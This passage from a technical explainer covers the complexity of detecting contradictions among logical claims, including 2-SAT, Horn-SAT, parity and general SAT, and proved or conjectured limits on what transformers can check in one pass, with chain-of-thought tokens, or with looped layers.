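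"Older than" claims correspond to one-way streets, as the first section described, and a contradiction is a route that returns to its start. To show that the problem is complete for NL, one also has to translate in the other direction, from a street map to a set of claims. Suppose a town has 100 junctions joined by one-way streets, and the question is whether one can drive from the station to the harbour. The reduction works like this:

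1. Invent a person for every junction at every minute from 0 to 100.
2. For each street from X to Y and each minute before the last, claim that the person for X at that minute is older than the person for Y one minute later.
3. To allow for waiting, claim that each junction's person at one minute is older than its person at the next.
4. Claim that the person for the harbour at minute 100 is older than the person for the station at minute 0.

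The claims from steps 2 and 3 are consistent, since everyone could be younger than all the people from earlier minutes. The last claim contradicts them exactly when a route leads from the station to the harbour. A program that could check whether the claims about these 10,100 people's ages are consistent could therefore determine whether such a route exists.

If-then claims that link two facts are also about one-way routes. Computer scientists call this problem 2-SAT. The facts can include denials, such as "Ana does not come". Each claim gives two arrows, because "if Ana comes, Ben comes" also means that if Ben does not come, Ana does not. The claims are contradictory exactly when, for some fact, one route leads from the fact to its denial and another leads back. Here is an example with five claims:

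- If Ana comes, Ben comes.
- If Ben comes, Cy comes.
- If Cy comes, Ana does not come.
- If Ana does not come, Di comes.
- If Di comes, Ana comes.

Ana can't come, because the claims about Ben and Cy would then imply that she doesn't come. She can't stay away either, because then Di would come, and if Di comes, so does Ana. If any one of the claims is removed, the rest are consistent. Each claim mentions only two people, but chains like these can be any length.

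Claims that a number is odd or even can be added together like equations. In the table's example, the second and third claims imply that an even number of the three voted yes. This contradicts the first claim, that the number is odd. A set of such claims is contradictory exactly when some subset of them adds up to "zero is odd". Deciding whether such a subset exists is complete for ⊕L.

The problem gets easier if each claim is only that two people voted the same way or that they voted opposite ways. Allender and colleagues show that this version of the problem is complete for L if the claims can link any two people. It is in TC0 if the claims follow the seating order around a table, as explained in the previous section.

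### Rules with several premises

A rule such as "if the door is locked and the alarm is on, the guard leaves" has several premises and one conclusion. Logicians call such rules Horn clauses and call the problem of checking whether they are consistent Horn-SAT. A simple method starts with the stated facts, applies every rule whose premises all hold, adds the conclusions to the facts and repeats until nothing new appears. The claims are contradictory exactly when the method derives something that the text denies. Every round except the last adds at least one fact, so the method finishes in polynomial time. The recipe problem from the first section has this form, with ingredients as premises and dishes as conclusions.

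Horn-SAT is complete for P because it can encode another P-complete problem, working out what a given circuit outputs. An AND gate with inputs a and b and output c becomes the rule "if a and b, then c". An OR gate becomes two rules, "if a, then c" and "if b, then c". NOT gates can be moved to the start of the circuit, where they only change which facts the set includes. The final claim is that the circuit does not output 1, so the set is contradictory exactly when the circuit outputs 1.

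These rules are harder than if-then claims because they have a second premise. With one premise per rule, a machine can follow a chain from fact to fact without storing the earlier ones. With two, it has to establish both premises, each of which may depend on two more. Nobody knows how to do this in general with logarithmic memory, even if the machine is allowed to guess.

### Claims without restrictions

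The circuit in the last reduction had fixed inputs. If the inputs are left open, the question becomes whether some choice of inputs makes the circuit output 1, which is NP-complete. Any problem in NP has a program that checks proposed solutions, and this program can be turned into a circuit and then into a few claims for each gate. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard version of this translation. An OR gate with inputs x and y and output z becomes three claims: if x, then z; if y, then z; and if z, then x or y. The last claim leaves a choice between two conclusions, which Horn clauses never do. Adding the claim that the checking program accepts makes the set consistent exactly when the original problem has a solution.

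A description of a situation in which all the claims are true proves that such a set is consistent, and this proof can be checked quickly. For contradictory sets, no known kind of proof is always short. Detecting contradictions is complete for a different class, coNP, which contains the problems whose "no" answers can be checked quickly.

The obvious method tries all 2^n combinations of true and false for n facts. In October 2026, algorithms by OpenAI and Anthropic reduced the time to 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) for claims with a fixed number of alternatives each. This refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that the time must grow at least as fast as 2^(εn) for some constant ε > 0. But the improvement is slight, since with logarithms to base 2, the factor multiplying n in the exponent is still about 0.97 for a million facts, before counting the hidden constant. Brunner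 and colleagues propose relying instead on a 1990 conjecture that is compatible with the new algorithms. It implies that no method can reduce the exponent to n^0.99, or to any fixed power of n below 1.

These figures are for the worst case. Peng and colleagues point out that programs for this problem can often handle very large sets of claims in practice, thanks to decades of work on the kinds of sets that come up.

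Claims with "every" and "some" can be consistent even if no finite situation makes them all true. Suppose that Ana is a member of a club, and that every member has a sponsor who is also a member and joined earlier. Ana's sponsor then needs a sponsor, who needs another, without end, so the claims are consistent only if the club can have infinitely many members. If the text lists all the members by name, each "every" claim can be written as a series of claims about individual members joined by "and", and the problem becomes the one in the previous row of the table.

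No program can correctly decide whether any given set of claims is consistent, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936. For any computer program, one can write claims that describe its starting state, define how each step follows from the one before, and assert that it never stops. These claims are consistent exactly when the program runs forever, and Turing showed that no method can determine this for every program. A checker that tries every possible proof will eventually find any contradiction that exists, but it may search forever if the claims are consistent.

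### Two theorems that classify the forms

The table lists examples, but for a large family of problems there is a complete classification. Fix a finite menu of forms, such as "if x, then y" or "at least one of x, y and z". Each form concerns a fixed number of facts that are either true or false, and every claim must use a form from the menu. Thomas Schaefer proved in 1978 that checking consistency is then either in P or NP-complete, with nothing in between. *A Topological Version of Schaefer's Dichotomy Theorem* (2023) lists the six ways for a menu to be in P:

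- Every form is true when all the facts are false.
- Every form is true when all the facts are true.
- Every form can be written as rules with at most one conclusion.
- Every form can be written as rules with at most one premise, which may offer a choice of conclusions.
- Every form can be written as claims that link at most two facts.
- Every form can be written as claims about odd and even numbers.

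Checking consistency is known to be in P only when all the forms of claim a text can use meet the same condition. The problem is in P for rules with several premises (Horn clauses) and for if-then claims about two facts, but it can be NP-complete for a text that mixes them. For example, "exactly one of x and y is true" links only two facts, but it lets y stand for the denial of x. Together with Horn clauses, that is enough to express any combination of "and", "or" and "not".

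Allender and colleagues refined this result within P, proving that every menu gives a problem that is either in AC0 or complete for L, NL, ⊕L, P or NP. So each check in this family is either easy enough for a circuit that cannot count, or too hard for one pass to do correctly at every length unless TC0 = L.

Their proof also shows that, for these menus, checking consistency is in AC0 exactly when there is a limit on the size of minimal contradictory sets. In the AC0 cases where contradictions can occur, each one involves either a fact and its denial, or a claim such as "at least one of these m people came" and denials for all m. The second kind can also be reversed, with "at least one of these m people stayed away" and claims that all m came. A minimal contradictory set therefore never has more than m + 1 claims, where m depends only on the menu. In all the other cases, the problem is at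 least as hard as anything in L, and AC0 circuits provably can't solve such problems. Since a limit on the size of minimal contradictory sets would put the problem in AC0, these cases have no such limit.

The nested claims and the cup problem can be complete for NC1, a class between AC0 and L, because they fall outside this scheme. Nested claims can have any length, so no finite list of claim types covers them. In the cup problem, the text gives the swaps in order, so a checker doesn't have to work out which one comes next.

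### Applying the ranking to transformers

Peng and colleagues apply several of these problems to transformers with any fixed number of layers. They chose 2-SAT, Horn-SAT and the odd-and-even problem because they think these underlie much of the common-sense reasoning that computers can do efficiently. Their proof shows that a machine with logarithmic memory can carry out a whole pass of the transformer, and it doesn't use circuits.

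The machine computes each attention average with nested loops over the positions and the entries of the vectors, so it stores only a few counters and partial sums. Whenever a calculation uses a vector from the layer below, the machine recomputes that vector rather than storing it. This is extremely slow, but each extra layer adds only a fixed number of counters.

Everything a transformer can do in one pass is therefore in L, so no transformer can solve 2-SAT this way at every length unless L = NL, or Horn-SAT unless L = P. For the odd-and-even problem, the condition is L = ⊕L. The entries in the table need weaker assumptions, because TC0 lies inside L. Even if L and NL were equal, one pass still couldn't solve 2-SAT at every length as long as TC0 was smaller than both.

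Peng and colleagues say that their theorem explains much of what Dziri and colleagues found in experiments published in 2023, where transformers did worse on tasks such as multiplying long numbers and solving logic puzzles as the number of steps grew. This explanation doesn't work for multiplication. Multiplying two numbers means evaluating one particular kind of circuit. Evaluating arbitrary circuits is complete for P, but multiplication is in TC0, so the theorem doesn't rule out a transformer that multiplies correctly in one pass.

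The theorem also has little bearing on short chains of reasoning. Peng and colleagues note that the limits apply only when a task needs more than about log n consecutive steps, which is about 12 for a text of n = 4,000 tokens. They call such results "mere warnings" but add that the difficulties often start at fairly small sizes.

### Translating prose into claims

Translating prose into explicit claims is separate from checking whether they are consistent, and even a perfect check can't correct a translation mistake. Suppose a text describes Ana as at least as old as Ben, Ben as at least as old as Cy, and Cy as at least as old as Ana. These claims are consistent because all three people could be the same age. If the translation replaces "at least as old as" with "older than", the claims become contradictory. The reverse replacement could hide a real contradiction.

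Mathematicians face the same problem when they use Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch, 2026) explains that someone may translate a theorem incorrectly, so that Lean verifies a different theorem from the one intended. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, 42% of them with complete Lean certificates. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) treats whether the formal statements match the original problems as a separate question, which people still had to check.

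A model that looks for contradictions in its own prose has to translate the claims into logical form and check their consistency in the same pass. If it misses a contradiction, it may have misread a claim rather than made a logical error.

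## How much do written reasoning steps or extra layers add?

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a fixed-depth transformer can solve exactly the problems in P if it writes a polynomial number of intermediate tokens before answering. These problems include checking the consistency of rules with several premises, which is complete for P, and of all the easier forms of claim in the previous section's table. A very short chain of tokens adds almost nothing, and checking arbitrary combinations of "and", "or" and "not" may need chains that grow nearly exponentially. Repeating the model's layers also adds depth, and some checks need far fewer repetitions than tokens.

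### Why reading tokens back adds depth

Each layer of a transformer works on the results of the layer below. If layer 80 works out that Ana is older than Cy, the lower layers can't use that result, even at later positions in the text. But if the model writes the result down, the result enters the next pass at the bottom and can go through all 80 layers again. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the result to zero. An 80-layer model that writes 100 intermediate tokens can do up to 8,080 layers of work in sequence, counting the pass that gives the answer. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "effective depth" and notes that it grows in proportion to the length of the chain.

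With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each written token holds at most 17 bits, while the vectors inside the model hold thousands of numbers. The work therefore has to break down into steps with short results. The steps also have to build on one another. A thousand notes that each depend only on the original text add no more depth than one such note, because the model could have computed them in parallel.

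Li and colleagues show that a model can compute the output of any circuit, however deep, by writing about one token per gate. They number the gates so that each gate's inputs come before it. The vector for each position in the chain stores the next gate's type and the numbers of its two inputs. In each pass, attention fetches the two input values, the feed-forward network applies the gate, and the model writes the result as a 0 or a 1.

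This works even at constant precision, where a single pass can solve only problems in AC0. But the position vectors contain the circuit, so each input length needs its own vectors. With polynomially many tokens, these transformers solve exactly the problems in P/poly, which contains P and some problems whose circuits no program could generate.

### How the number of tokens matters

Merrill and Sabharwal use the same weights for every input length. Their transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on long tapes. Each token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbols it writes and the direction it moves along each tape. Because the tokens never list a tape's full contents, the transformer finds the symbol at the machine's current position by adding up the moves so far and attending to the latest token that records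 a write there. A computation of t steps takes t tokens, plus those for the output.

An ordinary computer can also run the transformer. With n input tokens and t written ones, it processes at most about (n + t)² pairs of positions, so the total time is polynomial in n if t is. Together, the two directions prove that transformers that write polynomially many tokens can solve exactly the problems in P. The first direction assumes averaging hard attention, positions that attend only to earlier positions and not to themselves, and a small change to how layers rescale their inputs. The second needs none of these assumptions.

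Shorter chains of reasoning add less computational power. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can solve only problems in L if the number of tokens it writes grows only as log n. An argument by Li and colleagues lowers this limit to TC0, the same as for a single pass. For example, if a model writes 12 notes about a text of 4,096 tokens, and each note is a 0 or a 1, only 2^12 = 4,096 different series of notes are possible. A circuit can examine all of them in parallel, find the one the model would write, and output the answer that follows it.

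With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about n^17 possible sequences of log n tokens. This is still polynomial, so the theorem holds, but no one could build a circuit that large. A dozen well-chosen tokens could therefore help a real model on a text of ordinary length, but Merrill and Sabharwal report finding no specific reasoning task for which such a short chain is useful.

When the number of reasoning tokens grows in proportion to n, a transformer can solve any problem that a Turing machine solves in linear time. For the five cups, it writes the order of the cups after each swap, and each of the 120 possible orders can have its own token. The same number of tokens, in proportion to n, is enough to evaluate nested claims, because a Turing machine can work through the brackets from left to right and keep unfinished parts on its tape. With about n² tokens, a transformer can find routes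 on one-way roads, which is the problem behind "older than" claims.

Feng and colleagues prove that a four-layer transformer can solve sets of linear equations modulo any prime by writing out the school method of removing one unknown at a time. Modulo 2, this method handles claims about odd and even numbers. For m equations in m unknowns, the model rewrites the whole set about m times, which takes roughly m³ tokens, or 8,000 for claims about 20 people. Their theorem covers equations with exactly one solution, but the same method applied to a contradictory set ends in the false statement "zero is odd".

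No number of reasoning tokens would let a transformer always detect contradictions among claims that use "every" and "some" without restriction. An ordinary computer can run a transformer and its chain of thought, so a transformer that was always right would give a general method for detecting these contradictions. Church and Turing proved that no such method exists.

### Two checks, token by token

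To check "older than" claims, a model can start with one person and keep moving to someone younger. If it comes back to a person on its current path, the claims are contradictory. Here is a small case with a dead end:

- Ana is older than Ben.
- Ben is older than Di.
- Ben is older than Cy.
- Di is older than Ana.

| Token the model writes | How one pass finds it |
|---|---|
| Ana | She is the first person in the text. |
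| Ben | In one claim, Ana is older than Ben. |
| Cy | In the last claim about people younger than Ben, the younger person is Cy. |
| back | In no claim is Cy older than anyone. |
| Ben | The path reached Cy from Ben. |
| Di | In the other claim about people younger than Ben, the younger person is Di. |
| Ana | In one claim, Di is older than Ana. |
| contradictory | Ana is already on the path, and the model has not backed out from her. |

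The model writes eight tokens for four claims. Each row takes only a few lookups, so a small fixed number of layers is enough. To try Ben's claims one after another, the model must track which ones it has already tried. As the model reads the text, each claim can attend to the previous claim with the same older person. The model then starts with the last of Ben's claims and follows these links backwards.

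A repeated name signals a contradiction only if that person is still on the current path. If Ana is older than both Ben and Cy, and both are older than Di, the search reaches Di twice, but the model has backtracked from her before the second visit. When the model has backtracked from everyone on a path, it starts again with the next person in the text, and it answers "consistent" when no one is left. The search takes at most about three tokens per claim and two per person.

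For the ring of fifty people, the model writes the fifty names, the first name again and the verdict, which makes 52 tokens.

A similar procedure works for rules with several premises. Suppose a text states that the door is locked, that the alarm is on, that it is night and that the gate does not close. It also contains two rules:

1. If the guard leaves and it is night, the gate closes.
2. If the door is locked and the alarm is on, the guard leaves.

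The model goes through the rules in order, one per pass. It looks up each premise among the stated facts and the conclusions written so far, then writes either the new conclusion or "skip". If every fact has its own token, the chain looks like this:

1. **skip**, because nothing yet implies that the guard leaves.
2. **the guard leaves**, because both premises of rule 2 are stated facts.
3. **the gate closes**, because the model has returned to rule 1 and now has both premises.
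4. **contradictory**, because the text denies that the gate closes.

The model has to return to rule 1 because of future masking. The rule's position can't attend to what the model writes later, so nothing computed there can show that the rule's premises now hold.

With 100 rules, each round except possibly the last adds at least one conclusion, so there are at most 100 rounds. The chain then has at most 10,000 tokens, plus the verdict. If the rules are in a convenient order, one round of 100 tokens can be enough.

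### Lower limits on the number of tokens

Since 2025, researchers have proved that some problems need long chains, though only for simplified versions of the transformer. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers unique hard attention, where each position copies from just one other. They prove that the number of tokens needed to tell whether a string has an odd number of ones is proportional to the string's length. The claims about voters around a table have this form, so doubling the size of the table roughly doubles the length of the chain such a transformer needs.

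The proof fixes some of the input bits so that every attention head attends to only a few positions. Each written token then depends on only a few of the bits that are still free. If the chain is short, also fixing the bits that the tokens depend on determines every token, including the answer, and leaves many input bits free. Flipping any one of these changes whether the number of ones is odd but doesn't change the answer, so the answer is wrong for some inputs.

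Amiri and colleagues find that every problem a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve in one reading either is in AC0 and needs no chain, or needs a chain proportional to the length of the text. The five-cup problem needs a long chain. These results don't depend on unproved conjectures, but they don't apply to softmax attention, which can average over many positions. Softmax transformers can in principle tell whether a count is odd or even in one pass.

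*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) uses a different simplification. It cuts the text in two at an arbitrary point and assumes that only a few bits of summary and a few individual tokens can cross from the first part to the second in each pass. Telling whether a count is odd or even is then easy, because one bit summarises the first part, but taking a majority vote is hard, because the summary would have to contain the whole count.

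Under this assumption, they prove that a majority vote takes a number of tokens proportional to the number of votes, and finding a one-way route takes a number proportional to the number of roads. Following a single chain of links takes fewer tokens, because the number depends on the length of the chain, not the length of the text. In the ring of fifty people, for example, the model writes about fifty names even if the text also contains hundreds of unrelated claims.

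An ideal softmax transformer can take a majority vote in one pass, so these bounds depend on the assumption that real models can't reliably pass that much information around. Experiments by Tomlinson and colleagues give this assumption some support. When they gave GPT-5.2 problems about votes, routes and matching three numbers, the number of reasoning tokens it used grew roughly in proportion to the size of the input. Performance fell substantially when they restricted models to too few tokens.

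### Searching through arbitrary claims

For arbitrary combinations of "and", "or" and "not", a model may have to make assumptions and take them back. Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, construct a seven-layer transformer that does this for claims with up to three alternatives each. Four claims with two alternatives each are enough to show how it works:

- Ana comes or Ben comes.
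- Ana comes or Ben stays away.
- Ana stays away or Ben comes.
- Ana stays away or Ben stays away.

The model first writes the assumption that Ana comes. The third claim then implies that Ben comes, which contradicts the fourth. The model then writes the opposite assumption, that Ana stays away. The first claim now implies that Ben comes, which contradicts the second. Both assumptions fail, so the model answers "contradictory".

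In each pass, the transformer compares all the claims at once with its current assumptions. It represents both as vectors of zeros and ones, so that a dot product counts how many alternatives in a claim are still possible. If none are left, there is a conflict, and if only one is left, it must be true. The length of the chain therefore depends on how many assumptions the model has to try, and the theorem's limit does not depend on the number of claims.

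For p facts, that limit is p·2^(p+1) tokens, or about 42 million for 20 facts. The model usually needs far fewer, because each deduction rules out many combinations. Pan and colleagues built a working model from their construction and tested it on 102,000 random sets of claims with 4 to 20 facts. It was right every time, and its chains never exceeded 8p·2^(0.08p) tokens, or about 485 for 20 facts. If the same formula held for larger sets, 100 facts would take up to about 200,000 tokens, and 500 facts up to about 4 × 10^15.

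The seven layers are enough for any number of facts, but the vectors have to get longer as facts are added. A given model can therefore handle only a limited number of facts, while Merrill and Sabharwal's transformers keep the same weights for inputs of every length.

No known method avoids very long chains in the worst case. Tomlinson and colleagues explain that a computer can carry out each pass in polynomial time, so if a chain of polynomially many passes solved an NP-complete problem, P would equal NP. The algorithms of October 2026 that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis shorten the search only slightly.

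### Showing that claims are consistent or contradictory

The short proof that a set of claims is consistent is a list marking each fact as true or false, which theorists call a witness. For 500 facts, the list has 500 entries, and Pan and colleagues show that one pass can check it against every claim. Finding the list may take an enormous search, but if a model guessed it by luck, anyone could be shown that it was right.

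A refutation is a proof that no such list exists. One could check all 2^500 lists, but a shorter refutation might exist. In 1985, Armin Haken proved that some sets of claims have no short refutation in a proof method called resolution. Resolution combines two claims, such as "Ana or Ben comes" and "Ana stays away or Cy comes", into a new one, "Ben or Cy comes". It refutes a set when it derives a claim with no alternatives left.

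Haken's example resembles the hotel guests of the first section. If n + 1 guests each need their own room and there are only n rooms, the shortest refutation by resolution grows exponentially with n. Backtracking also takes exponentially many steps on this example, because any backtracking search that ends in "contradictory" can be rewritten as a resolution proof of about the same length. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi showed in 1988 that, with enough claims per fact, nearly all large random sets of three-part claims are contradictory and have only exponentially long refutations by resolution.

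For the hotel, it works much better to count the guests and the rooms, as a person would, and proof systems that can express counting also have short refutations. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in 1979 that a proof system can have short refutations for all contradictory sets only if NP equals coNP, which most theorists doubt. Here "short" means polynomial in the size of the set, and a computer must be able to check each proof in polynomial time.

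A model that always guessed the best next token could prove that any consistent set of statements is consistent by writing one token per fact. But if NP and coNP differ, it could not give a short proof of contradiction for every contradictory set.

This difference disappears for the easier forms of claim, where a model that has written out its reasoning can verify the result in one further pass. A ring of names, each claimed to be older than the next, proves that "older than" claims are contradictory, and a list of everyone from oldest to youngest proves that they are consistent. For rules with several premises, the written conclusions form a refutation, and the model can check all of them in parallel by looking up the rule and premises behind each one.

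### Repeating the layers

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it writes a token. The number of repetitions can increase with the length of the text, n, which gives the model more depth without more weights. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal show that a depth proportional to log n is enough to track the state of a system such as the five cups and to decide whether a route exists, two problems that fixed-depth transformers seem unable to solve.

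The gain comes from doubling, as in the previous section's circuit for finding rings. Suppose each of fifty people is said to be older than at most one other person. Each person's position initially stores the name of that other person. In every repetition, each position looks up the person it points to and copies that person's pointer, which doubles the number of claims its own pointer spans. After six repetitions, any pointer that has not reached a dead end spans 64 claims. With only fifty people, a path that long must include someone twice, so the claims contain a ring.

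If each person can be older than several others, the model has to track pairs of people, and it needs filler tokens for the extra work.

Repeating layers a logarithmic number of times achieves much more than writing a logarithmic number of tokens. Each written token carries at most 17 bits into the next pass, but each repetition passes on the vectors at every position. Repeated layers can therefore double the reach of all fifty pointers at once, while a chain of thought follows the links one at a time.

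In their paper on filler tokens, Merrill and Sabharwal show that transformers with averaging hard attention, polynomially many filler tokens and about (log n)^d repetitions of their layers solve exactly the problems in TC^d. This class is like TC0, except that its circuits' depth can grow as (log n)^d. Together, these classes form NC, the problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. Theorists generally believe that NC is smaller than P. If so, repeating the layers (log n)^d times is not enough for rules with several premises, for any fixed d, because the conclusions may have to be drawn one after another.

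| Form of the claims | Written tokens that are enough | Repetitions that are enough, with filler tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nested claims and five cups | Proportional to n | Proportional to log n |
| Equalities, "older than" and two-fact if-then claims | At most about n² | Proportional to log n |
| Odd and even | Polynomial | Proportional to log n |
| Rules with several premises | Polynomial | Polynomial, and no fixed power of log n unless NC = P |
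| Any combination of "and", "or" and "not" | Nearly exponential with the best known methods | Nearly exponential with the best known methods |
| "Every" and "some" | No number | No number |

With doubling, ordinary models also seem to have enough layers for many texts of realistic length. If one round of doubling took four layers, an 80-layer model could do 20 rounds in a single pass, enough for a ring of a million people. Width would be a harder limit than depth, because tracking every pair among a thousand people takes a million positions, and checking every possible person in between for each pair takes a billion comparisons per round.

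*Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a very small looped model, with 280 adjustable weights, that evaluates nested claims whose basic facts are already marked true or false. In each repetition, the model finds the most deeply nested bracketed expressions by counting opening and closing brackets, evaluates them all in parallel and replaces them with their values. It needs one repetition per level of nesting, and the number of levels can grow much faster than log n.

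Most public examples of looped language models come from research. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues released one with 3.5 billion weights that can repeat a block of layers as many times as the user chooses. Companies with leading commercial models generally don't publish such details, so outsiders can't tell whether those models repeat layers.

### Can a model verify work that exceeds its budget?

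Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that language models can't carry out or verify tasks that need more than a fixed amount of computation. For N input tokens and vectors with d entries, a pass takes about N²·d operations, regardless of what the tokens are. They found that Llama-3.2-3B, which has 3 billion weights, does about 109 billion operations on any input of 17 tokens. They conclude that if a prompt contains a task that takes n³ steps or more, with n smaller than N, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate". They extend the argument to a second model that checks the first one's answer, because it has the same limit.

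The number of operations in a single pass is limited, but it is a poor guide to what the model can do. Tracking five cups through n swaps takes only about n steps, far below the pass's budget of N²·d, yet one pass can't do it at every length unless TC0 = NC1. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that the difficulty with arithmetic is how well the work can run in parallel, not how much work there is.

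Sikka and Sikka give the example of multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ steps by the usual method. But the prompt must contain about 2n² numbers, so N is at least 2n² and the budget N²·d is at least 4n⁴·d, which is more than n³. The calculation also runs well in parallel, since each entry of the answer is a sum of n products. Another example is counting the strings of k tokens that can be made from n different tokens. A model can compute the answer, n^k, without listing the strings.

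A model's total computation grows with each token it writes. Sikka and Sikka consider whether this lets reasoning models overcome the limits, and write that "intuitively we don't believe they do." They argue that each pass has the same restricted power, and that a single step of the task may exceed it. This objection does not hold for any task in P, because Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem breaks the task into steps as small as one move of a Turing machine. A task that takes n³ steps is possible with about n³ tokens.

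They also argue that real models can't write nearly enough tokens for many complex tasks. This argument is stronger, and the theorem doesn't contradict it. At one elementary step per token, a million tokens are enough for a task of n³ steps only up to n = 100. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves say that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical. But each pass can do far more than one elementary step. For example, the transformer of Pan and colleagues compares every claim with its assumptions at once.

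Their main example of verification is the travelling salesperson problem, specifically checking that a given route through a set of cities is the shortest. For 20 cities, there are about 6 × 10^16 routes. Adding up the route's length is easy, but showing that no shorter route exists is like refuting a set of claims. That second task is hard in the worst case for every known kind of checker, including ordinary programs, so the example doesn't show a weakness specific to language models.

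Checking a calculation written out in full is much easier than doing it. In one pass over a finished text, a transformer computes which token it would write next at every position. If a model always picks its most likely token, one pass can therefore recompute every token in a chain that took thousands of passes to write, and a few more layers can compare them with the tokens actually written. This can verify the work as long as the chain fits in the context window and the method it follows is correct.

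## Which of these limits are proved, and which rest on assumptions?

Nobody has proved that a realistic softmax transformer needs more than one pass to check nested claims, "older than" claims or most of the other forms ranked earlier. Those limits rest on the assumption that TC0 is smaller than the classes above it. The proved limits apply to weaker models, namely transformers that can't count and transformers that have few layers and are small compared with the text. In October 2026, AI systems refuted several other popular assumptions about hardness. This undermined some claims about language models but didn't refute the assumptions about TC0.

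### Transformers that cannot count

In the early 1980s, Miklós Ajtai and, independently, Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved that AC0 circuits can't tell whether a string has an odd number of ones. Johan Håstad later showed that the number of gates a fixed-depth circuit needs for this grows exponentially with a power of the string's length. AC0 circuits can't compute a majority vote either, because if they could, they could also count the ones and tell whether the total was odd.

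This theorem also covers contradictions that don't seem to involve counting. Any string of bits can be turned into "older than" claims:

1. Invent a red person and a blue person for the start of the string and for each bit.
2. If a bit is 0, claim that each person from the step before is older than the new person of the same colour.
3. If a bit is 1, claim that each is older than the new person of the other colour.
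4. Claim that the last blue person is older than the first red person.

The chain that starts from the first red person changes colour at every 1. It ends at the last blue person, and so closes into a ring, exactly when the number of ones is odd. Each claim depends on at most one bit, so translating the bits into claims requires no counting. An AC0 circuit that could check "older than" claims for contradictions could therefore determine whether the number of ones is odd, which no AC0 circuit can do.

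A transformer with unique hard attention or constant precision therefore can't check these claims in one pass at every length, regardless of how the open questions about TC0 are resolved. The same limit applies to every form in the earlier ranking except plain facts and their denials.

### Pairs and triples in one layer

A single attention layer handles pairs far better than triples. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) compares two tasks on a list of N whole numbers below M. In the pair task, the layer must mark every number that can be added to another in the list to give a multiple of M. The triple task is the same, except that each number is added to two others.

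One attention head can solve the pair task with vectors of only three entries. It maps each number x to the angle 2πx/M and scores two numbers by multiplying the cosine of the sum of their angles by a large constant. The cosine is highest when the numbers add up to a multiple of M, so softmax gives nearly all the weight to matches. If there are no matches, the weight goes to a blank token.

The triple task requires a much larger layer. If the layer has H heads and their vectors have m entries of p bits each, the product mpH must exceed cN/log log N, for some constant c.

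The proof imagines two people who divide the input between them. It works equally well for a text with a three-way contradiction. Suppose a text lists a company's board members, then its shareholders, and ends with the claim that no board member holds shares. If Ana is on both lists, those two entries and the last claim form a minimal contradictory set. Now Alice receives the first list, Bob receives the second, and both know the last claim. They can run the layer together:

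1. For each head, Alice adds up the attention weights on her list, and the values multiplied by those weights. She sends Bob these sums, which take about mpH bits.
2. Bob adds the sums from his own list and divides to get each head's average.
3. He applies the feed-forward network and reads off the verdict.

Andrew Yao proved in 1979 that if there are n possible names, Alice and Bob must exchange at least n bits in the worst case to find out whether their lists overlap. The layer's heads together must therefore be able to carry nearly that many bits.

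A second layer makes this example easy, because the two-layer method for finding a fact and its denial also finds a name that is on both lists. The proof therefore shows that one layer is weaker than two, but it does not show that deep models miss three-way contradictions.

The bound is also weak for models of realistic size. The largest GPT-3 model has 96 heads per layer and, according to Sanford and colleagues, 128 entries per head. At 16 bits per entry, mpH is about 197,000, while the model's context window is 2,048 tokens. Unless the constant c is large, the theorem doesn't rule out even a one-layer check at that length.

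Sanford and colleagues conjecture that, however many layers a model has, some measure of its size must grow as a power of N for it to solve the triple task. They don't expect this to matter much for ordinary language, where related words usually provide clues. If two of the three numbers are always next to each other, two small layers are enough, because the first can add neighbouring numbers and the second can solve the pair task. If all three are within K positions of one another, one layer with vectors of length growing as K log N is enough. By analogy, a contradiction among three neighbouring sentences should be much easier to find than one whose parts could be anywhere in a long document.

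### Following links through several layers

Another proved limit concerns function composition, which means using the result of one lookup to make the next. Suppose a text lists the city where each manager works, then each employee's manager, and finally claims that Ana's manager works in Paris. A checker has to find that her manager is Ben before it can look up his city.

Peng and colleagues prove that a single transformer layer can't reliably look up Ana's manager in one list and then that manager's city in another if the lists have more entries than the layer has parameters. The last position can retrieve the manager's name, but it can't use the name to look up the city until the next layer. The theorem guarantees some errors, but it doesn't show that the layer is usually wrong. They also prove that for longer series of lookups, the number of reasoning tokens a single layer needs grows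 at least as fast as the square root of the problem's size.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, prove the first such limit for more than one layer that doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. Their task has L lookups, and the text gives the lists in the opposite order to the one in which the checker needs them. A transformer with L layers and future masking fails if

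H·d·p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where H is the number of heads, d the number of entries per head, p the number of bits per entry and n the length of the text.

With one more layer, a tiny model is enough. H can be constant, p can grow as log n, and d can grow as a fixed power of log n. The order of the lists makes each layer necessary. Future masking prevents an entry in an early list from using the results of lookups in later ones, so only positions near the end can follow the links, one per layer. An encoder has no future masking and can join links from different lists in parallel, so it needs only about log L layers.

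In their proof, Chen and colleagues model each part of the text as a player who sends messages to later players, with one round per layer. After each round, they find a large collection of possible early lists that the later players can't tell apart, while keeping many intermediate results possible. After L rounds, the final player would have to give the same answer for lists that require different answers.

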